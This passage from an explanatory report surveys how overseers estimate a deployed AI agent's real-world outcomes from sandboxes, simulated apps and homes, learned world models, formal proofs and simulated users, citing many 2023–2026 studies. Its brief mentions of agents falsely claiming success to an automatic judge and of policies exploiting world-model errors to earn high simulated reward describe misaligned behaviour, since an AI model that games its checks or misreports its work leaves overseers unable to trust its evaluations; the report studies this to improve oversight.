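| Action: what the agent can do | The sandbox has one tool called "send order", and the real system has two with that name |
| Transition: what follows an action | Tools in the sandbox always answer, and a real one sometimes times out |
| Reward: how the result is valued | The test counts correct orders, and the company also cares about fees and delays |

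Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with results from a study of multilingual tool use. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and the error rate of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software required English.

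Once an overseer has thought of a difference between the sandbox and the real system, she can measure its effect. For example, she can add a second "send order" tool to the sandbox and run the agent again. She still has to learn from other sources how often real systems have two such tools.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, introduced 22 kinds of fault into 199 short tool-use tasks, basing each fault on a bug report or a published study. Across 21 models, misspelled or reworded text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, confusing duplicate tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20, and failed tool calls lowered it by about 30. Misleading information about the cost or speed of tools lowered it by about 40, often because the model chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher price.

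Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Failed calls lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29 points and lowered the score of Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, by 38. But apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, all the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the strongest agents of 2026.

These figures do not estimate the gap in real use. In the tests of failed calls, Zhou and colleagues made the agent's first call fail every time, so the results show how much a failure hurts performance but not how common failures are. If a real service failed on 1% of calls, an agent making one call would lose about 0.3 points, but an agent making 31 calls, the average in the software-repair runs described earlier, would meet at least one failure in 27% of its runs.

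### Checking a simulated home against a real one

The most direct way to test a simulator is to do the same thing in the simulator and in reality, then compare the results. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for smart homes. It used SimuHome, an existing simulator for testing home-control agents, and a real home where Home Assistant, a common control program, ran the smart lights. Each trial ran the same command in both and used the same check to decide whether each had succeeded.

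A light may misreport its own state, so a camera provided an independent check. A session counted only if the camera images differed in brightness between on and off by at least 10 units and at least 20 times the normal variation between frames. When the camera failed this test, as it did in some sessions at midday and dusk, the trial was recorded as having no verdict, because counting it as agreement would have overstated the simulator's accuracy.

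The quantity Zhan and colleagues care about most is the false clearance risk:

$$\text{FCR}=P(\text{fails in reality}\mid\text{passes in the simulator})$$

The false clearance risk is the share of a simulator's passes that an overseer about to release an agent should expect to be wrong. It differs from the overall rate of disagreement. A simulator that fails everything is useless, even though it never clears anything wrongly.

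The simulator passed all 240 light trials in the main test. In the real home, the result depended on what one checked and when.

| Check in the real home | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| Reported state, when the command returns | 240 |
| Reported state, after a set delay | 20 |
| Light as seen by the camera, after a set delay | 42 |
| Final state, once everything has settled | 0 |

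All 42 failures on camera were lights that were still visibly on up to a quarter of a second after the command to switch off. The false clearance risk was 17.5% for "the light is off after the set delay" and 0% for "the light ends up off". In most homes only the final state matters, and the simulator was right about that every time. The brief failures matter to an agent that checks its work after a tenth of a second, and would matter more for a heater on a smart plug than for a lamp. Zhan and colleagues used lights because a delay in switching one off does no harm.

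A fixed script chose the commands in these trials, so the failures came entirely from the environment terms. The pattern was the same when an agent that plans its own actions chose the commands. In 32 trials that passed in the simulator, the camera recorded 12 brief failures, and every light settled correctly.

Some discrepancies lasted longer. When someone turned on a television without using the home's software, the software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. Opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes instead of 40.

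### Why a second simulator didn't help

Comparing two simulators did not expose their mistakes in the light trials. Zhan and colleagues ran 160 of the trials through a second simulator, S5-HES, and it gave the same result as the first on every trial that both could evaluate. Both simulators passed lights that the camera showed failing.

The second simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not assess the 40 trials checked after 0.05 seconds. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the false clearance risk for visible effects from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials dropped out. Agreement between simulators is evidence only if they would make different mistakes, and two simulators that assume a light switches off instantly will make the same mistake.

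### Forecasting which passes will fail

Earlier measurements in the real home were more useful. For each type of check, direction (on or off) and chain of devices, Zhan and colleagues counted how many simulated passes, $n$, they had tried in reality and how many, $k$, had failed. They then forecast the risk for a new pass as

$$\hat r=\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1}$$

If 12 of 30 earlier passes had failed, the forecast would be 40%. The added half keeps the forecast from being exactly 0% or 100% after only a few trials.

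They fixed these forecasts, then tested them on a chain of devices they hadn't measured physically, in which a door sensor controls a lamp. In all 11 sessions, the forecasts had smaller errors than a simpler method that ignored which type of check was involved. The failures were thus partly predictable, but the test covered only 132 trials in one home. The passes also came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from the simulator. Six of the last eight sessions produced identical results, so the eight count as fewer than eight separate confirmations.

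A table of how long each device usually takes did even better in seven of those eight sessions. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.034, compared with 0.088 for the forecasts. Timing a particular lamp therefore appears to be a better way for an overseer to predict whether it will be late.

The researchers also ran the audit in an office and a second home and found no false clearances in 200 trials. At both sites, the software for the lights reported a change only after the device had confirmed it, which removes one source of error. But the cameras at these sites couldn't time events shorter than a second, so the trials can't show whether the lights had brief failures like the 42 in the first home.

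### Phone apps tried on real phones

There is similar evidence for agents that operate phones. Wu and colleagues trained a small model in their simulated apps and tested it before and after training on 59 tasks, both in the simulator and on a real phone. Its success rate rose from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator and from 32.2% to 72.9% on the phone.

The gap $G$ for the trained model is only 3.8 points, but with one attempt at each of 59 tasks, the real-phone figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers describe the experiment as an existence proof that training in the simulator can carry over to a phone. In the simulator, a program could read the answer from the saved state, but the researchers had to review the phone runs by hand because an AI judge working from screenshots got 12 of 118 wrong.

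A small average gap can hide many disagreements on individual tasks, because tasks that pass only on the phone offset tasks that pass only in the simulator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *Trace2World*. They used language models to rebuild 50 apps from 1,570 recordings of people using the real ones, trained an agent in the rebuilt apps, and ran it on 100 matched tasks in simulation and on real phones. The final agent got the same result in both on 85.0% of tasks. It passed 10.7% only in simulation, which leaves 4.3% that it passed only on the phone. If it succeeded on 60% of tasks on real phones, its simulated success rate would be about 66%, and the false clearance risk, the share of simulated passes that fail on the phone, would be 10.7/66, or 16%.

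Wang and colleagues give an example of how such a pass can arise. In Meituan, a Chinese delivery app, tapping "disable quick pay" opens a confirmation box but doesn't change the setting yet. When they rebuilt the app with a competing method, the first tap switched quick pay off. A test that checks only the final setting passes this version, and an agent trained in it could learn to tap once and leave, so quick pay would stay on when the agent used a real phone.

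How builders check a rebuilt app strongly affects how much of an agent's gain from training carries over to real phones. In one condition, they tested each app against the original recordings. In another, they used tests derived from the app's own design, which can contain the same misunderstanding as the app. Gains in simulation were similar, at 16.7 and 17.7 points. On real phones, agents trained in apps checked against recordings kept 94% of the gain, while the others kept 55%. The share of tasks passed only in simulation was 10.0% with the recording checks and 18.3% with the design-based tests. As with the second home simulator, checks helped little unless they used evidence from outside the simulation.

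### Websites that nobody can reset

An overseer could test the agent on live websites instead of imitations. Xue and colleagues tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 popular sites and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%, although developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older test.

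The study is good evidence that a test can mislead for reasons unrelated to simulation. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so this isn't a gap between a sandbox and reality. Its tasks were easier. A crude program that typed each task into Google and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample, compared with 22% of a sample of the new tasks. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to pass agents that falsely claimed success.

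*ClawBench* (2026), which has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, has the same limitation. Leading models do much worse on it than on earlier web tests, but the tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure a sandbox's error. Measuring that would require running the same tasks on a replica and on the original site, as the phone researchers did with apps.

Live tests also have problems. As *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes, a failure on a live site can mean that the agent couldn't do the task or that the site didn't let it. Xue and colleagues left out sites protected by captchas, so their scores don't show how agents perform there. Their test also can't be repeated exactly, because no one can restore the websites as they were in early 2025. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 later runs on the same benchmark scored 42.3%, well below Operator, despite using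 the newer GPT-5. The software around the model was different, and the websites may have been too, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the lower score.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) defends sandboxes as a way to find out which of two models is better. This requires testing both under the same conditions, which needn't reproduce everything in the world. That seems right for choosing between two purchasing agents. It doesn't help much with deciding whether the better one is safe to release, since that depends on how often it will fail, not on its rank.

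### Simulated computer networks

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which people and AI agents practise attack and defence. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 25 specialists who met in November 2025. Copying the machines accurately is feasible, because widely available software can run the same operating systems and programs on virtual computers, but imitating the people who use and attack those machines is harder.

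In most ranges built for training defensive agents, the attacker follows a fixed strategy. An agent that has learned to beat a predictable attacker may do badly against one who adapts. Including ordinary users matters just as much, because without them an agent can protect the network by cutting off traffic that real employees need and still pass the test. When the agent being tested is the attacker, a range without defenders can show whether it can break in, but not whether someone would have noticed and stopped it.

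Many simulators also simplify timing. On a real network, hundreds of processes run at once and messages arrive out of order, but in these simulators the agent and the network take turns. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents can learn from quirks of a simplified simulator, do very well in it and then behave unpredictably outside it. Their paper reports expert judgement and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

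### Correcting a sandbox with a few real trials

An overseer needn't choose between many cheap simulated runs and a few expensive real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, describes a method called SureSim that combines them. In its simplest form, the idea is to run a large number of tasks in the simulator, repeat $n$ of them in reality, and correct the simulated success rate by the average difference on those $n$:

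$$\hat p_{\text{real}}=\bar s_{\text{all}}+(\bar r_n-\bar s_n)$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ is the success rate over all the simulated runs, and $\bar r_n$ and $\bar s_n$ are the real and simulated success rates on the $n$ tasks done both ways. Like the doubly robust estimate in the second section, this estimate is right on average even if the simulator is bad, as long as the overseer picks the $n$ tasks at random.

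A good simulator makes the overseer's estimate more precise. Assuming again that the final agent of Wang and colleagues succeeds on 60% of real tasks, 100 real trials with no simulator give a standard error of 4.9 points. Adding a great many simulated trials lowers it to about 3.8, as if the overseer had run roughly 165 real trials. That gain is useful, though smaller than one might expect from a simulator that gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the simulated and real results disagreed on 24% of tasks, equally often in each direction, this simple version of the method would not lower the standard error at all.

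Such pairs are still rare. According to the survey, most results for agents that write code to control robots come from simulation alone.

How much an overseer needs to check a sandbox against the real system depends on where the agent's actions take effect. If the purchasing agent only enters orders in the company's own database, the sandbox runs the same code on the same data, so it reproduces the database's responses very nearly exactly. The overseer can place a few real orders to see whether a busy server or a different setting changes anything. Running the agent in the sandbox then lets the overseer predict the outcome almost as well as single outputs.

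When an action reaches software that belongs to someone else, the overseer has to rely on an imitation of that software. The phone studies suggest that a careful imitation can estimate the overall success rate to within a few percentage points and still be wrong about roughly one task in seven. Phone apps are also easier to imitate than, say, a supplier, who may answer the same email differently on different days. An app usually responds to the same tap in the same way, and recordings show what it does.

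Neither phone study tested irreversible actions. Wang and colleagues excluded them, and Wu and colleagues dropped 8 of 67 candidate tasks because they were irreversible or depended on accounts that the researchers couldn't reproduce. In the simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 64% of its attempts at seven payment tasks, and there was no sign that it ever refused. An overseer can learn from this that the agent will submit a payment. The simulation didn't cover whether the bank would have let the payment through or whether anyone could have got the money back.

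## Learned world models as test grounds

The phone apps in the last section behaved regularly enough for researchers to rebuild them. It is much harder to write rules for how a towel folds when a robot pulls one corner, or for everything that hundreds of web services might return to an agent. A world model learns such responses from recordings. It generates the next observation from the history so far and the agent's latest action, which gives an estimate of the environment term $E$. An overseer can copy and reset a world model like any other program, but this helps her predict an outcome only if the model responds as the real environment would.

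### The test loop

Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers can give a policy the same task in a world model and on a real robot. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, test robot policies inside generated video. Each test starts from a photograph of a real scene and works as follows:

1. The policy receives the camera images and a written instruction, and chooses a short series of arm movements.
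2. The world model receives the earlier images and these movements, and generates the next images.
3. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements. The loop continues for 30 simulated seconds.
4. A judge, the vision-language model GPT-4o, looks at one frame per second and gives the run a score from 0 to 5.

The world model never receives the instruction. This is a sensible precaution, because a video model given the goal could generate video of the task succeeding whatever the arm did.

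Jeon and colleagues ran 4,186 of these tests on eight policies, which took 100 hours of computing on H100 chips. The videos last about 35 hours in total, so one chip runs the tests slower than real time, but a hundred chips could finish them in an hour.

Generated video often breaks down when the robot touches something. Objects disintegrate or change shape in the gripper, and a judge that only records success or failure would count these errors as policy failures. The scale therefore gives partial credit for progress made before the video breaks down. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but it also means the score isn't a success rate.

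### Comparisons with real robots

Jeon and colleagues compared their scores with RoboArena, a public leaderboard of trials on real robots. Across the eight policies, the correlation was 0.989, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. When they used the share of successful runs instead of the 0–5 score, the correlation was 0.901. With only eight policies, the usual 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.98. They don't report how many real trials the leaderboard figures are based on.

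On about 100 sampled runs, the judge also scored roughly one point higher than people did, and it sometimes recorded a success when nothing in the scene had changed.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 policies on tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, running its own 20 trials of each on a real robot and 50 in the world model. The real and predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.877. This is lower than RoboWorld's figure but in some ways more informative, because it comes from 360 known real trials and compares success rates directly. Even a perfect world model would give a correlation below 1 here, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 trials.

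The researchers' main finding concerns training data. They let a robot play with objects for 30 hours, partly overnight and unattended, and trained the world model on the recordings, which included many missed grasps, slips and collisions. For comparison, they trained a second model on six hours of people demonstrating the tasks. The second model's most common error was to show the robot succeeding when the real robot had failed.

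This is probably because people who record demonstrations mostly record successes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robot datasets in general. A model trained on such datasets gets many examples of a cup rising after a gripper closes near it, but few of the gripper missing it.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this without collecting new robot data. They altered recorded arm movements so that some would miss, generated videos of the results, and trained the world model to avoid defects that people had learned to spot, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. On 160 test cases with altered movements, the number of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 77 (48.12%) to 10 (6.25%). The best competing model had 12, so it is hard to tell which of the two is better.

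The arm in the generated video followed its commands almost equally well before and after this training. A world model can therefore reproduce the robot's movements accurately and still be wrong about what they do to the cup. The study also has no real trials of the altered movements. Viewers can tell that a floating cup is wrong, but if the gripper narrowly misses and the cup stays on the table, they can't tell whether a real gripper would have caught it.

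Other studies use different standards of comparison. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with matched recordings of real robots on eight tasks, and found that following the robot's actions over a long run mattered more than producing realistic images. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) also used a real robot and reported a strong correlation. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.99, but with success rates in LIBERO, a physics simulator. This shows that the two simulators agree, but both might be wrong about what would happen in a real kitchen.

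| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real-robot leaderboard, 8 policies | Correlation 0.989 for scores, 0.901 for success rates |
| Yin and colleagues | 360 real-robot trials, 18 policies | Correlation 0.877 |
| Ma and colleagues | Real-robot recordings, 8 tasks | Following actions matters more than realistic images |
| Wang and colleagues | Real robot, several tasks | Strong correlation |
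| Davies and colleagues | Another simulator | Correlation 0.99 |
| Li and colleagues | People's judgement of the videos | Implausible interactions down from 48.12% to 6.25% |

### Why a high correlation can hide a wrong failure rate

Suppose four policies fail on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of real tasks, and a world model wrongly shows half of each policy's failures as successes. In the world model they fail on 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The simulated and real failure rates have a correlation of exactly 1 and rank the policies in the same order, but each simulated rate is half the real one. A developer choosing among the four would pick the right one, but an overseer whose limit was 5% would approve a policy that fails on 10% of real tasks.

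Errors by the judge have a similar effect. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a comparison of 13 vision-language judges in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on real successes and on real failures. If it is right 77% of the time on each, a policy with a true success rate $p$ will appear to have a rate of

$$0.77p+0.23(1-p)=0.23+0.54p$$

Policies that actually succeed 90% and 60% of the time then score about 72% and 55%. The ranking is still correct, and over enough trials the correlation would again be 1. But a policy that fails once in a thousand tasks would appear to fail 23% of the time, because almost all the recorded failures would be the judge's mistakes.

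A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If their real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points and the simulator adds an independent error of 5 points, the correlation is 0.98. If the policies are all good and their rates vary by only 3 points, the correlation with the same simulator is 0.51. A test on a mixture of strong and weak policies is therefore poor evidence of whether the world model can compare two versions that are nearly ready for release.

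Rare harm is even harder to predict. RoboWorld runs about 520 tests per policy, so an accident that happens once in 10,000 tasks would probably not appear even in a perfect simulator. Such an accident may also be missing from the training data. Yin and colleagues limited the robot's joints to prevent drastic movements while it played unattended, so their recordings contain few of the movements most likely to break something.

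An unfamiliar policy can also take a world model outside its training data. In the PlayWorld tests, the comparison models tended to generate familiar or unrealistic outcomes when a policy handled objects in ways their training data rarely showed. Jeon and colleagues tried to extend their method to unfamiliar places by editing photographs to show scenes such as a spacecraft interior or a mine tunnel. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard, so the new backgrounds hardly changed the simulated ranking. Nobody had run the robots in those places, however, so the result doesn't show whether the real ranking would change.

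### How many real trials a simulator is worth

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, the method described in the last section for correcting a simulated success rate with a few real trials, and uses it to test robot arms. If the tasks are drawn at random, SureSim gives a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability. A bad simulator makes the range wider but doesn't lower that probability.

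In experiments with a physics simulator, SureSim needed 20–25% fewer real trials to produce a range of similar width. The same calculation works with a learned world model. In one reported case, the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

The overseer can often do better by choosing how much weight to give the simulator. In the last section's notation, where $\bar r_n$ and $\bar s_n$ are the real and simulated success rates on the $n$ paired tasks, her estimate is

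$$\hat p_{\text{real}}=\bar r_n+\lambda(\bar s_{\text{all}}-\bar s_n)$$

If the $n$ tasks happen to be easy, the simulator will score them higher than the rest, so the second term lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of this adjustment, and SureSim's basic version uses $\lambda=1$.

Let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of single real and simulated results, and $r$ the correlation between the two results on the same task. With unlimited simulation, $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

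$$\frac{\sigma_r^2-2\lambda r\sigma_r\sigma_s+\lambda^2\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

The variance is smallest when $\lambda=r\sigma_r/\sigma_s$, where it equals $\sigma_r^2(1-r^2)/n$. Real trials alone would give $\sigma_r^2/n$, so using the simulator multiplies the variance by $1-r^2$, and $n$ real trials with the simulator give the same variance as $n/(1-r^2)$ real trials without it.

| Correlation per trial | What 20 real trials are worth |
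|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 105 |

The benefit is small until the simulator is very good. The rebuilt phone apps in the last section gave the same result as the real phone on 85% of tasks, which makes $r$ about 0.69 under the assumptions made there. With the best weight, 100 real trials are then worth about 189, compared with 165 at a weight of 1. In practice the overseer has to estimate the weight from her few paired trials, which reduces the gain.

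The $r$ in this formula is the correlation between simulated and real results on single trials of one policy. The robot studies instead correlate average results across policies, so RoboWorld's 0.989 can't go into the formula. For example, a simulator could decide each trial by a coin toss weighted to the policy's real success rate, such as 60%. It would rank policies perfectly, with a correlation of 1 across them. But its results wouldn't show which tasks a policy fails, so $r$ would be 0 and 20 real trials would still count as only 20.

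Paired trials also do not solve the problem of rare failures. If a failure occurs on one task in 10,000, then 20 real trials will almost certainly contain none, and the overseer will have nothing to correct the simulator's estimate with.

### Language models that imitate tools

For software agents, the world model can be a language model, as in OpenAI's tool simulator. Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with ToolEmu. GPT-4 imitated 36 tools, such as email and banking, from written descriptions, and a second model judged whether the agent had done anything dangerous. The team ran 144 test cases without building any of the tools. In one version, GPT-4 set up situations in which the agent was likely to fail.

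Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures would be valid in the real world. So about three in ten alarms were false, which is tolerable if the aim is to find problems for engineers to investigate. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the runs that passed would have failed in the real world. To estimate that, someone would have to repeat a sample of them with real tools.

A language model that is free to make things up can also contradict itself, for instance by accepting an order and then reporting that no order exists. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the designers specify in advance what each action does and returns, and the language model only applies these rules and tracks the results. If an agent sets a device to "do not disturb", later queries show that setting. This makes the test consistent, but its accuracy now depends on the designers' knowledge of the real device,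 as in an ordinary sandbox.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) relies on recordings of past exchanges instead. At each step, a language model looks up similar exchanges and proposes a response, and ordinary software checks the response before adding it to the simulated state. But a recording can be relevant without being true of the present case. An old reply from the stock system shows the format of such replies, but the 300 valves it lists were in another warehouse last year. The model therefore has to separate evidence about format from evidence about facts.

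*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains one language model to imitate seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, websites and phones. Its test set comes from real interactions between frontier models and standard benchmarks, so each predicted response can be compared directly with the real one, a check that ToolEmu lacked. An overseer would still need to know how errors in single responses change the result of a whole task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, likewise concludes that how accurately these models match the real environment limits how useful they are for guiding an agent's actions.

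In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for deciding what a test in a world model can be used as evidence for. At L0, the lowest, the simulated world looks plausible but need not respond to actions, so a test there shows nothing about a policy. At higher levels, developers check the simulated world's responses against real behavior within a stated range of conditions. L3 requires evidence that failures outside this range can be recognized, and a procedure for telling the simulator's errors from the policy's. A good result in simulation predicts a good result in reality only at L4, and only within the stated range.

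The ladder is useful because researchers often support a claim about one level with evidence from a lower one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates plausible videos but ranks policies or estimates their success incorrectly. OpenAI also measured plausibility when it tested its tool simulator and found that a judge could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. The company's later comparison with its employees' use of the model was closer to the evidence L4 requires.

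### Why training in a world model finds its errors

A world model's errors are more serious when developers use it to choose or train the policy than when they only use it to test a fixed policy. Suppose 100 policies all have a true success rate of 60%, and the world model's estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 72.5% of the time. With 10,000 policies, the highest estimate will be about 79%. The top policy is no better than the others and ranks first only because its estimate has the largest upward error.

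Training does something similar, but it changes the policy step by step in whatever direction raises the simulated score. If the gripper closes beside a cup and the generated cup still rises, this counts as a success, and training makes the policy close the gripper there more often.

Yin and colleagues observed this directly. Training inside their world model raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. But with longer training, some policies kept improving in the model while getting worse on the robot. In the world model they used for comparison, policies also learned movements that made no sense in reality but earned high simulated rewards. Some of these policies still worked well on the real robot, perhaps because the situations in which they had learned those movements never occurred there.

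The researchers recommend checking progress on the real robot and stopping training early, or keeping the new policy close to the original. An overseer can also keep one world model for testing that developers never use for training. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If both learned from the same successful demonstrations, they may both wrongly show the same cup being lifted, much as two smart-home simulators in SimVerity passed the same late lights.

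### Proofs about a world model

All these tests sample a limited number of runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes proofs that cover every run a world model allows. The framework combines a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. A specification for the purchasing agent might require a probability of at least 99.9% that the company never pays for valves that don't arrive.

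Such a proof would cover rare events that a million simulated runs might miss, provided that the world model includes them. The world model could still differ from the real world. If it could be wrong by 0.1% at each of 100 steps, then by the earlier bound, a proven probability of 99.9% in the model guarantees only about 90% in the real world.

The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this idea. ARIA planned for experts, with help from AI, to write a mathematical model of one domain, such as an electricity grid. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that other software could check. By 2025 ARIA was funding work on the mathematics and on possible applications.

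In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a less strict version called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the available data, estimate how likely each one is, and use them to answer questions. As a guard on an AI agent, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

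Keeping several theories protects against relying too much on one world model. Suppose one theory has a 95% probability of being right and gives an order a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a 5% probability and gives the same order a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 1.6%, sixteen times the more probable theory's estimate. A more cautious guard could act on the 30%. But if none of the theories includes the way harm actually comes about, the average will be too low.

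Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system. The 2024 and 2025 publications on Guaranteed Safe AI, Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI set out research plans. None of them includes a case in which a proof about a world model correctly predicted what people would do.

### Whether the models can be good enough

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees of this kind are unlikely to work against the main threats from AI any time soon. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. The harms that people fear most, such as a new pathogen or large-scale manipulation, depend on bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model or measure accurately enough. The world also changes, so a machine with a guarantee would need repeated inspection to check that it still matched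 its description.

The evidence from robots supports part of this objection. World models trained on thousands of hours of recordings still make mistakes about what happens when a gripper touches a cup, and the behavior of a sales manager is much more complex than that of a cup.

One reply is that a useful guarantee doesn't need a model of everything. Engineers already use limited models in factories. *When the World Is the Test Suite* includes work on industrial control programs in which a model of the equipment replaces prohibited trials. A valve controller in a chemical plant has few inputs, and people have measured the equipment's behavior for decades. A world model of that equipment could therefore reach an accuracy that a model of the valve market couldn't.

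Another reply is to make the model conservative, so that it allows for more than is likely to happen. The overseer can assume only that the rate $q$ at which suppliers agree to proposals is between 10% and 60%, without knowing that it is 40%, and prove what holds for every value in that range. If the agent proposes $42 with probability 0.7, the chance that it pays that price to one supplier is between 7% and 42%. If it may try ten suppliers until one agrees, and their answers are independent, the chance of a sale at $42 is at least 65%.

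The guarantee weakens as the model allows for more kinds of supplier behavior. If the model also allows for suppliers who all give the same answer, the guaranteed chance of a sale falls from 65% to 10%, and if it allows for suppliers who refuse everyone, the chance falls to zero. Unlike a price limit built into the payment system, a guarantee that the valves will arrive requires an assumption about how suppliers behave, which the overseer has to base on evidence about them.

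Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback if the world departs from the model. For the purchasing agent, the fallback could be to stop ordering and call a person, which does little harm if the warehouse is full. It works less well if the first sign of trouble is that a supplier has disappeared with the money.

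## Simulated users compared with real people

The cheapest way to simulate the sales manager is to instruct another language model to play her part. Developers already test customer-service agents and medical chatbots with simulated users. Researchers can check a simulated user by giving the same tasks to real people and comparing the results, as they would check a simulated phone against a real one.

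### A chatbot's diagnosis and a patient's

The clearest comparison between a model's outputs and their outcomes is a medical trial. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and asked them to deal with medical scenarios as if they were at home. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important symptom, and he has just finished stressful exams, which is irrelevant.

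The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked and mostly used Google. Participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and what they would do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided on the right answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and the right action in under 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question. VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that the control group named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases.

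Someone who saw only the models' own scores would probably have expected the models to help, and running them more times wouldn't have corrected that expectation.

### Where the answers got lost

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. In its conversations with participants it did so 65.7% of the time, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The two drops are similar in size, at 29 percentage points and at least 31.

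The first loss comes from what people typed and how the model interpreted it. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, wrote about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't mention where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Two others described the same bad headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light in slightly different words. The chatbot told one to go to the emergency room and treated the other's headache as a minor problem.

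CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users. The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that they found misleading or incorrect information from the models too. One model gave a participant an emergency number with too few digits.

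The second loss came after the model replied. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions and participants adopted 1.33, and about a third of those adopted were correct. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* attributes this partly to replies that mixed good and bad advice, which users found hard to tell apart.

An overseer could have found the first loss by replaying real patients' messages, but not the second, which happens after the model replies. When participants received a relevant suggestion, they kept it at most 53% of the time, assuming none of them named a relevant condition that GPT-4o had left out.

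That 53% could change with a different chatbot. Andrew Bean argues that a chatbot should share the work of finding out which symptoms matter, as doctors do by asking questions. A model that asked more questions and suggested fewer conditions might reduce both losses, but finding out would require another test with people.

### What simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. They told it to use the chatbot to assess the symptoms in the scenario, to write short messages in lay language, and not to use medical knowledge or invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases.

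That is much closer to the human result than 94.9% is, and an overseer relying on it would have anticipated more than half of the drop. But she would still have made the wrong decision, because she would have expected people with a chatbot to beat the control group's 47.0%, and they didn't. Bean and colleagues add that neither the simulations nor exam-style benchmarks could predict when a model would fail with real users.

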